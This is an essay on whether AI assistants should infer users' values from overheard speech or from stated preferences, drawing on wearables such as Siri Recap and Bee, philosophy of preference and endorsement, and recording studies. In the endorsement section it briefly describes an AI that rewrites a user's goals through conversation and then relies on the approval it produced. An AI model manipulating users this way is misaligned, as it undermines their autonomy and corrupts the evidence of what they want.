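# Should AI assistants infer a user's values from private speech or from stated preferences?

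## What an assistant can hear and what it can be told

AI assistants are programs that answer or act on requests made in ordinary language. Current assistants draft messages, keep calendars, order groceries and send reminders, and much of that work depends on what the user cares about. An assistant that plans someone's weekend has to guess whether she would rather see her family or stay at home with a book. It can base the guess on what she has deliberately told it or, if she wears a microphone, on what she says to everyone else.

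Which of these is better evidence of her values is a separate question from whether the assistant may use it, since a remark could be excellent evidence and still be none of the assistant's business. A third, practical question is what the assistant should do when the two sources conflict.

Until recently, private speech was barely available as a source of information about a user's values. Conversations at home usually left no record, and when people did record them, the audio took too long to listen to. Now a watch and a phone can together transcribe speech, and a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns from very large amounts of text) can summarize a day of messy transcript in a few lines.

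Suppose a woman tells her assistant on Sunday, "help me keep up with my brother." The assistant puts his birthday in her calendar, proposes a call every other week and drafts a text asking about his new job. On Thursday she is talking to a friend about her brother, wearing a watch through which the assistant can hear her, and says, "I can't stand him." She is not talking to the assistant and has not withdrawn her request, and the next reminder is due on Friday.

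Her remark on Thursday is unguarded talk, which is what "private speech" means here. It covers speech or messages that a person means for other people or for herself, and does not address to the assistant. Psychologists use "private speech" differently, for the way children talk themselves through a task.

### Siri Recap and Live Rewind

In September, Apple (2026) announced two listening features for its watch, meant to help users remember key moments from their conversations. Both reached developers on 3 November in the first beta of watchOS 27.3 (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026) and were still in beta at the start of December. They run only on the Series 12 and Ultra 4 and stay off until the wearer turns them on.

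Siri Recap is a case of ambient capture, which means recording or transcribing the talk around a device without a separate command for each utterance. The wearer schedules it by time or place (for example, "only at work") or switches it on and off by hand. According to Apple's support document, a sealed-off part of the watch's chip encrypts the audio and passes it to a matching part of the paired iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. It then sends the condensed text and some contextual information to Apple's servers, where a language model writes a short summary and returns it. Apple says that it stores neither the audio nor the text on its servers, and that nobody, including Apple, can access them. Only the summary remains, which the wearer can read, edit, delete or export. She can also set it to disappear within seven days unless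 she saves it.

The condensing step matters most for inferring a person's values from the summary. In this step, the phone removes filler words, repetition and content "suggestive of conversation tone". The summary does not label speakers, even as Speaker A and Speaker B, although it may include names that people say aloud. Thursday's remark might therefore be summarized as frustration with a relative. The summary would not show whether the woman or her friend said it, or whether she was laughing.

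When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice, Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as a word-for-word transcript that doesn't identify the speakers, and the watch plays a chime to alert people nearby. The text disappears about half a minute after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

Apple does not claim that either feature learns the wearer's preferences or values. It advertises a version of Siri that "understands your personal context", but it presents Recap as something like the notes a person might jot down after a conversation.

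### What reviewers of Siri Recap found

Apple designed Recap to favour conversations in which the wearer takes part, using signals such as how long and how intelligibly people speak. This did not work well for Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), Cox describes chatting with a café barista who did not know the watch was listening, then sitting down to type. The watch summarised that chat, but it also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, which Cox was ignoring, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), which relays more of Cox's test, says that at home the watch picked up his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. His partner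 read the summary of the session and said it was inaccurate. Whatever the other customers might object to, their holiday plans are not evidence about Cox.

In *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), republished by IT Brief, a CNN reviewer describes a different set of mistakes by the watch. One recap of a private conversation between the reviewer and their husband got an important health detail wrong. Another named the reviewer as the producer of a Los Angeles musical, when a friend had been talking about an acquaintance who was helping to produce it. Dialogue from television and video games appeared in the app in the same form as real conversation. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Victoria Song of The Verge had a similar problem with her watch, which summarised TikTok videos she was watching as though they were part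 of her life. Song attributed this to Apple's decision, made for privacy, not to train the feature on the wearer's voice, which makes it much harder for the software to tell when the wearer is actually in a conversation.

This evidence comes from a few reporters' experience of unfinished software, and it doesn't establish an error rate. Some recaps were good. One gave CNN's reviewer a detail for a forthcoming story, and a colleague who had missed a meeting found the recap a fair account of it. But mistakes about who said what are a problem if the aim is to learn what someone cares about. A person who attended a meeting can spot a garbled summary of it, but she may never read a profile that credits her with a friend's ambition, and nothing in the profile would show that it was wrong.

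The safeguards cause some of the trouble. After two weeks of testing, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded that they limit the feature's usefulness. In one log from Thanksgiving week, CNN's reviewer found a bullet point that recorded only a reassurance that there would be enough food. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that much of a conversation's meaning lies in the suggestions and tones that Apple's process discards. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) doubted that an assistant can know more about its user and still preserve privacy, in a remark that EPIC (2026) reposted from the CNN review. The beta is consistent with that doubt so far, but it is one design, and a company could presumably keep tone and speaker labels only on the device.

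### Amazon's Bee

Bee, a small wearable from a start-up that Amazon bought in 2025, retains much more. A button starts and stops it, and a green light shows while it captures speech. Amazon says the device processes speech in real time and never stores audio. It does keep transcripts and summaries. Customers can delete these, and only they can open them unless they choose to share them. Capture also ends after 15 minutes of silence, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*.

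Amazon says that Bee also analyzes months of conversations, together with email, calendar entries and health data, and reports trends in how the customer feels, shifts in her relationships and themes that recur from week to week. It recommends personal goals on that basis, and can draft an email when she mentions needing to send one. According to Bee's help page, the product learns "your patterns, preferences and relationships over time". Amazon therefore claims that Bee infers preferences but not that it measures values, although its description of the moments Bee captures includes "what we care about".

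One of the insights Amazon advertises is the gap between how customers think they spend their time and how they actually spend it. Amazon is suggesting that a record of someone's days can correct her own account of them, which is the strongest reason for wanting overheard speech. It supports this with customers' experiences but offers no test.

Bee's owner can also ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for her Bee insights, as Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* explains. When Amazon announced two new models in October 2026, it promised personalised shopping recommendations based on what Bee learns, a feature that TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity* called deeply unsettling. Guesses about what the owner wants, drawn from the same transcript, can therefore be used to help her or to help a shop sell to her.

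### Assistants that remember what users tell them

Chatbots can build up a picture of a user from what the user types or says to them, usually while trying to get something else done, without a microphone listening in the room. ChatGPT has been able to carry details from one conversation to the next since 2024, and Claude and Gemini have since gained memory features too.

Amazon describes "conversations and preferences" as flowing in both directions between Alexa at home and shopping on Amazon. What a customer shares with Alexa informs her shopping, and her conversations, browsing and purchases on Amazon inform Alexa. Apple keeps past exchanges with Siri in a dedicated app, where the user can return to them. In *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple promises that it does not use transcripts of requests to build a marketing profile and never sells them.

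Alexa's memory therefore stores requests, passing comments and purchases together. These are different kinds of evidence, so it helps to have separate words for them.

### Preferences and values

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, either when someone asks her or when she gives the assistant an instruction such as "Help me keep up with my brother." A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chooses or does. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in economics in 1938. In the strict textbook version, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. If a woman who asks for help keeping up with her brother lets his calls ring out on evenings when she is free to answer, that is evidence of a revealed preference.

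An inferred preference is what a system concludes, rightly or wrongly, that a person wants, based on any evidence. A profile note such as "wants less contact with brother" would be an inferred preference whether the system based it on unanswered calls, Thursday's remark or a questionnaire. An endorsed preference is one that the person, on reflection, approves of having and wants others to act on. She may state a preference that she doesn't endorse, for instance because her mother is standing next to her. She may also endorse a preference that she seldom acts on, such as wanting to call home.

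Values are broader than any of these. A value, such as loyalty or independence, is a lasting standard by which a person judges many choices, whereas a preference may concern one phone call. Researchers comparing people's values usually start from a list of ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up in 1992: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict, as self-direction and conformity do. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 values.

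The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The respondent reads descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, such as someone who thinks it very important to help those around her, and answers "how much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. The scorer averages her answers to the portraits for each value, then subtracts her average across all the portraits, because some people agree with nearly everything. Someone who averages 5.0 on benevolence and 4.2 overall gets +0.8, while someone with the same benevolence average but 5.1 overall gets −0.1, which means that she ranks benevolence slightly below her other values. The full set of scores is a value profile, which shows how much a person cares about each value on a fixed list.

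The woman's two sentences don't match well under this scheme. Her request might come from benevolence, or equally from conformity or tradition if she thinks a sister ought to call. "I can't stand him" doesn't correspond to any entry, since disliking one man is not a standard for judging many choices. A system would have to make several inferences of its own to change her score based on that remark, and language models can get each of them wrong.

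### Where unguarded talk fits

The textbook inference from revealed preference requires a choice in which the person gives something up. Overheard talk doesn't meet that requirement, even though it is unprompted and seems to slip out. When the woman says that she can't stand her brother, she gives up nothing that bears on him. At most, her choice to say it reveals that she felt like saying it to that friend at that moment.

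The remark isn't a stated preference either, because nobody had asked her what she wanted and she wasn't giving anyone an instruction. She was talking to a friend who knows the brother, knows how she talks and heard what came before. The friend would probably not conclude that she wanted the birthday reminder cancelled. The assistant gets the words without most of that background. Any preference it draws from them is an inference, which she may or may not endorse.

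Conversations with the assistant fall somewhere between the instruction and the conversation in the kitchen. Suppose that on Sunday she had typed, "my brother is impossible, anyway, help me write him something nice." She addresses all of it to the assistant and knows the assistant will process it, but only the second half is a request. The first half resembles what she might say to a friend, and a chatbot with a memory could store it and bring it up weeks later, in a conversation about where to spend Christmas. Bee's Voice Notes are a similar mixture, because the wearer speaks a passing thought to herself but has pressed a button to record it. With Live Rewind, she can also deliberately give the assistant words it overheard. If the friend says something about the brother, and the woman presses the crown, saves the text and asks Siri about it, she has given the assistant the friend's words.

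## What makes a value a person's own

A company that promises an assistant attuned to its user's "real values" has to decide which of her wants count as those values. A user who asks for help staying in touch with her brother, and then says she can't stand him, has at least two conflicting wants. Economists have usually looked at what a person chooses. Other writers ask what she would want if she knew more, or which of her wants she approves of having. Each standard works well in some cases and gives badly wrong answers in others, and assistants that follow different standards will sometimes do opposite things for the same user.

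### Choice

When Samuelson proposed revealed preference, he wanted a theory of demand that didn't rely on guesses about what goes on in a shopper's head. He put one condition on her choices, now called the weak axiom. Suppose she buys basket *x* at prices *p*, although basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*, where *p·x* is the cost of *x* at those prices). If she buys *y* on another day, at prices *q*, then *x* must have cost more than *y* that day (*q·x* > *q·y*). A shopper who breaks this rule has picked *x* over *y* and also *y* over *x*, so no single ranking fits her choices.

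The best argument for this standard is that choosing one thing means giving up another. A person gives up nothing by saying in a survey that family comes first, but to spend Saturday at her brother's, she has to give up a day at home with a book.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that economists expected too much of a single preference ranking. They used it to describe a person's choices and also to represent her interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asked, in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He thought that a person with no use for the distinctions between these concepts "must be a bit of a fool".

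Sen's main counterexample is commitment, in which a person chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have had. For example, a woman might visit a brother she dislikes because she thinks it right, even though she expects to drive home miserable. An economist who infers her welfare from her choices would conclude that the visit was the best thing she could have done for herself that day. He could defend this conclusion by defining her interests as whatever she chooses, but then it would show only that her choices are consistent. In *Rational fools*, Sen calls defining interests this way "definitional egoism".

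People also make mistakes, and it is hard to tell a mistake from a preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't learn both what an agent wants and how rational it is from behaviour alone. Roughly, behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how they turn wants into action. A woman who doesn't answer her brother's calls may want to avoid him and be acting on that want. She may also want the opposite and reliably act against it, or have no wants in the matter and leave the phone unanswered out of habit. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same unanswered calls. To choose between them, the observer has to make an assumption about what would count as a mistake.

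### Informed preference

The economist John Harsanyi dealt with mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of preference. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. A man who orders mushroom soup has a manifest preference for it, but if the mushrooms are poisonous, his true preference is for something else. A waiter who knows about the mushrooms would not help him by bringing the soup.

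The philosopher Peter Railton added a step in 1986. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual, less informed self to want. The step matters because the two versions need different things. Someone who knows every street doesn't need a map, but she would want a version of herself who didn't know them to carry one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

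This standard is attractive because most people accept this sort of correction and would thank the waiter for it. It works less well for larger questions. The philosopher Connie Rosati has argued that full information would change the person who received it. To know vividly what it would be like to live as a nun or as a soldier, the adviser would need something close to the experience of each, and those experiences would alter what she cared about. It isn't obvious why the original woman should defer to an adviser who had changed in this way.

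Franklin and colleagues also point out that requiring conditions such as calm and time to reflect is itself a preference about how to form preferences, and that some people feel their true wants emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Harsanyi's definition discounts a remark made in anger, but a woman who trusts her anger and thinks she is too polite when calm would reject that discount.

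Nobody can interview the fully informed adviser, so an assistant that claims to act on the adviser's behalf could easily substitute its own judgment. More information would also do little to help a drinker who knows exactly what alcohol is doing to him and drinks anyway.

### Caplan and Alexander on urges and goals

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such a drinker has simply shown what he wants. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), Caplan divides the reasons people don't do something into constraints (they can't) and preferences (they would rather not). Flu is largely a constraint, because it reduces what the body can do. Alcoholism, on his account, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, such as a career or a stable family.

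Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. If a threat would make someone stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Milder incentives often work too. Caplan cites studies in which demand for hard drugs falls when the price rises, and others in which many heavy users quit for a moderate payment. He discounts what drinkers say about themselves, since professing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions".

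In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects that Caplan's test counts too many things as preferences. When Alexander had shingles, a viral infection, he itched so badly that he couldn't stop scratching, though he would have sat on his hands with a gun to his head. By Caplan's test, the virus had only given him a new taste for scratching. Alexander would rather divide wants by whether the person approves of having them, and he calls the approved ones "goals" and the others "urges". He imagines a machine that beams into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself in the face, which Caplan could resist in theory but never does. Caplan doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable, and he loses his job and his friends because of it. Alexander argues that Caplan would surely want to destroy the machine and that other people should help him.

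Alexander also puts numbers on the conflict. Alice wants to stay in and read with strength 20 and to attend her child's wedding with strength 100. Then a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room. The strongest want wins, so she misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, a fear of death of strength 9,999 would get her to the chapel, but that would show only that a strong enough want can override the urge. Her staying home shows that the urge was stronger than her wish to attend, and an assistant that took it as evidence of how much she valued the wedding would be badly wrong.

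Caplan had already answered part of this in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, a reply to an earlier post by Alexander. He grants that people often wish they had different preferences, but denies that the wish turns a preference into a disease. He also doubts that the divided self is very important in practice. If it were, he says, stickK.com, a site where people put up money to commit themselves to their goals, would be a tech giant. That is a reasonable challenge, although the people who most need such a site may be poor at signing up for it. Neither man has persuaded the other, and Alexander says in a later post, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, that his view hasn't changed.

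Caplan and Alexander are mainly arguing about what counts as an illness, which an assistant doesn't need to settle. Alexander has the better argument on the narrower question of which wants to serve, because the gun test measures what a person is able to do and doesn't show which of her wants she would like help with. Caplan's suspicion of easily expressed regret still holds. It is easy to tell an assistant "help me drink less", and just as easy to tell a friend over a glass of wine that one has no intention of stopping.

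### Endorsement

Alexander's distinction is close to one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in to the craving, Frankfurt says, the force that moves him is in an important sense not his own. A willing addict takes the same drug and doesn't mind being moved by his craving. The best argument for endorsement as the test of a person's own values is that it distinguishes these two men, even though they make the same choice.

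Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, classify preferences by whether a person likes something and how she feels about that preference. She may like a thing and be glad she does, or like it and wish she didn't, which is a guilty pleasure. Dislikes divide the same way into "righteous-hatred" and "guilty-hatred". They caution that a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. For example, a man may be ashamed of the films he loves and still be annoyed with an assistant that hides them.

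Gary Watson raised the standard objection in 1975. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority over the first. If a desire counts as the person's own only when a higher one backs it, then the higher one needs backing too, and the series never ends. If the higher desire doesn't need backing, then stopping at the second level is arbitrary. The man's love of bad films could be his own, and the shame could be the desire that isn't. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can end the series by identifying herself decisively with one of her desires, but Watson thought that this only renamed the problem.

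Watson proposed looking at what a person judges worth doing, as distinct from what she wants at any level. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath doesn't value drowning the child, however strong the urge, because she sees nothing good in doing so. His account fits the meaning of "value" as a standard for judging choices better than Frankfurt's does. It also avoids the regress, since someone deciding what to do normally asks which course is better and seldom asks which desires she would like to have.

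Two practical problems remain. First, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong want. For example, a mild wish to be someone who enjoys opera isn't a reason to buy that person a season ticket. Second, the approval may result from the AI's own influence. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) imagines an AI that can rewrite a person's goals in a pleasant ten-minute conversation, after which she might sincerely endorse her new goals. An assistant that talks to its user every day could therefore produce the approval it later relies on, so the user's approval is good evidence only if the assistant didn't produce it.

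### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him. He has grown up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is stealing from a woman who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox aboard so that they keep away. Afterwards he feels low because he is sure he has done wrong.

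Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Usually the judgment is sound and the temptation is bad. Huck's case is the reverse, which the philosopher Nomy Arpaly calls "inverse akrasia", according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*.

If endorsement decides which values are Huck's own, then his real value is respect for Miss Watson's property, and his loyalty to Jim is an urge. Alexander's definitions would put that loyalty in the same category as the itch. Gary Watson's version has the same problem, since Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in. Later in the novel, Huck writes Miss Watson a letter saying where Jim is, then tears it up. An assistant that served only his endorsed preferences would have helped him write and send it.

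A defender of endorsement could say that Huck got lucky, because a stray feeling pushed him the right way. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) treats the scene as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which leaves some room for that reply. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) leaves much less. On her reading, Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim about his hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he never concludes that slavery is wrong. When the men question him, he is responding to what makes betrayal wrong, even though he couldn't say what that is. So his motive is more than a stray feeling, because it reflects a better understanding of Jim than his principles do.

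Under the informed standard, a fully informed Huck might well advise the actual Huck to protect Jim, but only if knowing the facts would rid him of the moral beliefs he grew up with. It might not, since many slaveholders knew the people they enslaved very well and still held such beliefs.

Huck's case is a serious objection to the view that endorsement makes a value a person's own, and it gives an assistant more reason to attend to unguarded talk. An assistant that had heard the conversations on the raft would know something about Huck that he would have denied if asked. But the example shows more clearly that Huck's unendorsed motive is good than that it is his own, and readers can easily mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of views on which conduct reveals who someone really is, whether or not she endorses the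 values behind it. It concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves.

### Which side people call the true self

Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested that slide in 2009 with two stories. In one, loosely based on Huck Finn, a man believes he should advance the interests of his own race at the expense of others. He sometimes feels drawn to racial equality, acts on that feeling, and wishes he could stop. In the other, the man believes in equality but feels drawn to discriminate. Neither man approves of his urge, so by the endorsement standard neither values what he is drawn to.

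Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave each of 54 undergraduates one of these stories. The students rated whether the man "actually values" what the urge drew him towards, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. They also agreed more that his true self, "the person he really is deep down", was drawing him to equality (4.07) than to discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of his feelings and beliefs barely differed between the stories, but they were more willing to treat the urge as his own when it was a good one.

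An earlier set of studies, by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe, comes closer to the case of a user whose private speech conflicts with their stated preferences. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but had concluded on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but had concluded that homosexuality was wrong. The researchers asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say yes for the accepting belief and no for the condemning one, and conservatives tended to say the reverse, so neither group consistently favored reason or feeling.

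Philosophers have been more consistent. In a similar real case, a man named Pierpont disapproved of his own homosexual desires. Oxford's Practical Ethics blog reports Knobe's observation that the public tends to see the urges as the real self, while most philosophers identify it with the commitments a person endorses.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two of the three original studies with 803 Americans, but not the third, which set belief against desire. Participants read about people who had changed, and rated on a nine-point scale how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23. When the changes were political, liberals gave 6.11 to liberal changes and 4.89 to conservative ones, while conservatives gave 5.57 to liberal changes and 6.63 to conservative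 ones. This political split was much larger than in the original study.

The tendency has exceptions. Lee and Feldman's participants still thought that changes for the worse reflected the true self more than the surface self, and in one story, about a boss, more of them attributed his bad change to his true self than attributed his good change to it. But the tendency is widespread. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reviews studies that found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among misanthropes. The only manipulation they know of that removed it was telling participants outright that someone's true self was bad. These findings show how people talk and judge, but not whether anyone has a true self or what is in it.

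The findings are a problem for designers who claim to find users' real values. Suppose a company pays people to read transcripts and select the remarks that express what the wearer truly cares about. The readers' selections will partly reflect their own morals. Checking whether the readers agree wouldn't reveal this bias, because readers with similar morals would agree for that reason. A language model trained on their selections could reproduce the bias.

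Asking the user to confirm her profile helps, but she isn't neutral either. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves, on average, 82.8 out of 100 for being good and 15.0 for being bad. If an assistant tells a woman that deep down she is devoted to her brother, she may agree because she finds the description flattering.

The designer could say instead that the assistant follows what users do, or what they approve of on reflection. Both claims are testable. Or she could decide openly that the assistant will support users' kinder motives over their crueller ones. Harsanyi kept these steps separate. He corrected preferences for ignorance and error, and then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that society should count. He treated that exclusion as a moral decision, not as a claim that nobody truly has such preferences.

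### Gabriel's six targets and the brother

In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, listed six things that aligning an AI system with someone might mean, which developers don't always keep separate. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) draws on Gabriel's work to criticise the common assumption that a system which behaves as people prefer must also share their values. Each of Gabriel's six meanings assumes a different standard, and the example of the assistant with a reminder due on Friday shows why the differences matter.

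| Target | What the assistant follows | Standard it assumes | Friday's reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The words of her request | Her authority over the assistant | Send it |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the request | Her authority over the assistant | Send it, if she meant regular contact |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows | Choice | Drop it, if she keeps avoiding his calls |
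| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Harsanyi's and Railton's | Depends on what she doesn't know |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Well-being, whatever she happens to want | Depends on whether contact does her good |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines that | Morality | Depends on what sisters owe brothers |

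"Values" in Gabriel's list means moral standards for what the system should do, which is broader than the scores in a value profile. None of the six items is endorsement in Frankfurt's sense, although "values" comes close when the individual defines those standards.

Thursday's remark matters little to several of these targets. Her instruction still stands, and Samuelson's standard relies on choices, so a single unanswered call would count for more than the remark. If she complains about him every week and still drives two hours to see him, her choices favour the reminder, though Sen would add that she may visit out of commitment and get no pleasure from it.

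The informed standard could support either side. Perhaps she is furious because he missed their mother's birthday, and doesn't know that he was in hospital. If she knew, she would want the reminder and probably a softer text. Or she might not know that he has been borrowing money from their mother with no plan to repay it. The assistant may not know either of these things, and it can't learn them from four angry words.

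If endorsement makes a value her own, the answer depends on how she feels about her dislike, which the assistant can't tell from her remark on Thursday. It may be what Ashton and Franklin call guilty-hatred. She can't stand him but wishes she could, and she asked for reminders because she knew she would otherwise give in to her irritation. In that case the remark is no reason to cancel them and, if anything, suggests she was right to ask for help. Or it may be righteous-hatred. He treats people badly, she thinks she is right to dislike him, and she made her request on Sunday because their mother was in the room. In that case the reminder serves a want she doesn't endorse.

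Huck's case suggests that a motive a person doesn't endorse may be a better guide than her principles. Suppose she sincerely believes that a good sister keeps in touch whatever happens, and feels ashamed of disliking him. Suppose also that he belittles her on every call, though she has never put this into words. Her dislike would then be a response to something real that her principle ignores, which would make it the better guide. Most people who heard the story would probably say that the dislike was the real her. They might say the opposite if he were gentle and lonely and she merely found him dull, although her feelings and principles could be the same in both cases.

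## What unguarded talk reveals and what it hides

Whichever standard an assistant follows, it needs evidence of what its user wants, and questionnaires, the usual source, have known faults. Someone filling one in knows that somebody will read it and may shade her answers to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. She also answers only once, from memory, about situations she isn't in. Nobody had asked the woman about her brother on Thursday, so she had no questioner to please. She will talk about him again next week, to other people, in response to real events.

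Some evidence supports this case for overhearing. In *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) asked 216 students about everyday acts such as expressing gratitude or sympathy, and put the same questions to 982 people who knew them. The students were then recorded for several days. The students and their acquaintances agreed moderately well with each other, but neither group's answers matched the recordings well. Bollich treats the recordings as the objective measure and concludes that the answers were inaccurate. But a few days of audio may have missed much of what a friend had seen over several years.

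### The Electronically Activated Recorder

Bollich's students wore a small audio recorder of a kind that psychologists have used since 2001. The standard version, the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), began as a modified tape recorder and is now a phone app. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A participant clips the device to her clothes for two to four days. It records 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, except between midnight and six, and a passcode keeps her from finding out when it is on. At the end she can listen to the clips in private and delete any she likes. Research assistants wait until she has finished before they transcribe the rest and mark each clip for whatever the study is counting.

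The method captures what a bystander would overhear, including habits that people overlook or would rather not report, such as swearing and sighing. It misses anything they do silently.

### How often people talk about right and wrong

*The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) pooled EAR recordings from 542 Americans. The participants were healthy adults in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and adults over 65. Coders read 50,961 transcribed snippets and looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), their opposites, and general moral words such as "right" and "wrong". They found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets. The five concerns accounted for 3.9 percentage points and the general words for the other 0.8.

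The coders weren't especially strict, since they counted "I love you too sweet pea" as care and a cry of disgust as degradation. Even so, their figure is far below people's own estimates. Atari and colleagues asked 581 other Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the answers averaged 21.5%.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the estimates were about whole conversations and the recordings were short snippets. Someone who complains once about a dishonest landlord during a half-hour dinner has had one conversation that touched on morality, but the recorder would sample that dinner two or three times and probably miss the complaint. Snippet length can't explain the whole gap, though, because when the researchers ran a language model over 111,886 private Facebook posts, it found moral language in only 2.2% of them. Atari and colleagues suggest that people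 overestimate how often they talk about morality because they easily recall striking examples, confuse what they said with what they wished they had said, and like to think of themselves as moral.

The study collected about 94 snippets per person, so a typical participant supplied only four or five with any moral content, spread over ten categories. That is too few to rank a person's values. A watch that recorded all day would capture at least ten times as much talk, which would help, but its software would still have to identify the small share with moral content.

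Moral talk is also only one kind of talk that gives evidence about a person's values. Schwartz's list of values includes achievement, security and hedonism, and a woman who tells a friend how hard she worked for a promotion gives some evidence about how much she values achievement without making any moral claim. The 4.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much overheard speech could inform a value profile.

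### Whether people talk about what matters to them

Atari and colleagues assume that people talk more about what matters more to them. This is plausible, since people discuss food and relationships more than the price of shoelaces. If the assumption holds, morality may matter less in daily life than philosophers and ordinary people suppose, and the researchers think we should take that possibility seriously. They also warn that talk is not the same as thought or action, and that recordings and self-reports may measure different parts of moral life.

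Another explanation for the silence is that, as Atari and colleagues note, when everyone expects a certain kind of conduct, people may mention only the breaches. An honest cashier has no reason to mention at dinner that she didn't take anything from the till. Similarly, a woman who visits her mother every Sunday may talk mostly about the traffic on the way. Her loyalty to her mother is settled, so she has no reason to discuss it, and a system that counted mentions would score it low.

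Another set of EAR recordings suggests that how often people talk about something can be a poor guide to how often they think about it. In *Conversational Time Travel*, Demiray, Mehl and Martin (2018) sorted clips from 51 American and 81 Swiss adults by whether the speakers were talking about their own past, present or future. Most clips were about the present. The speaker's past came up in 10 to 14% of clips, depending on the group, and the speaker's future in 3 to 7%. But when other researchers have asked people what they are thinking about, most have found thoughts about the future at least as common as thoughts about the past, and some have found them twice as common.

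Demiray and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of each activity. People tell stories about the past to keep a conversation going, grow closer or give advice, whereas they do much of their planning alone. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison is between recordings of some people and reports by others. But if the pattern is real, overheard talk underrepresents people's plans, which are an important part of what an assistant would need to know. The woman might spend an hour telling her friend what her brother did last summer and never mention that she has been wondering whether to invite him for Christmas.

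### What a pattern of remarks can show

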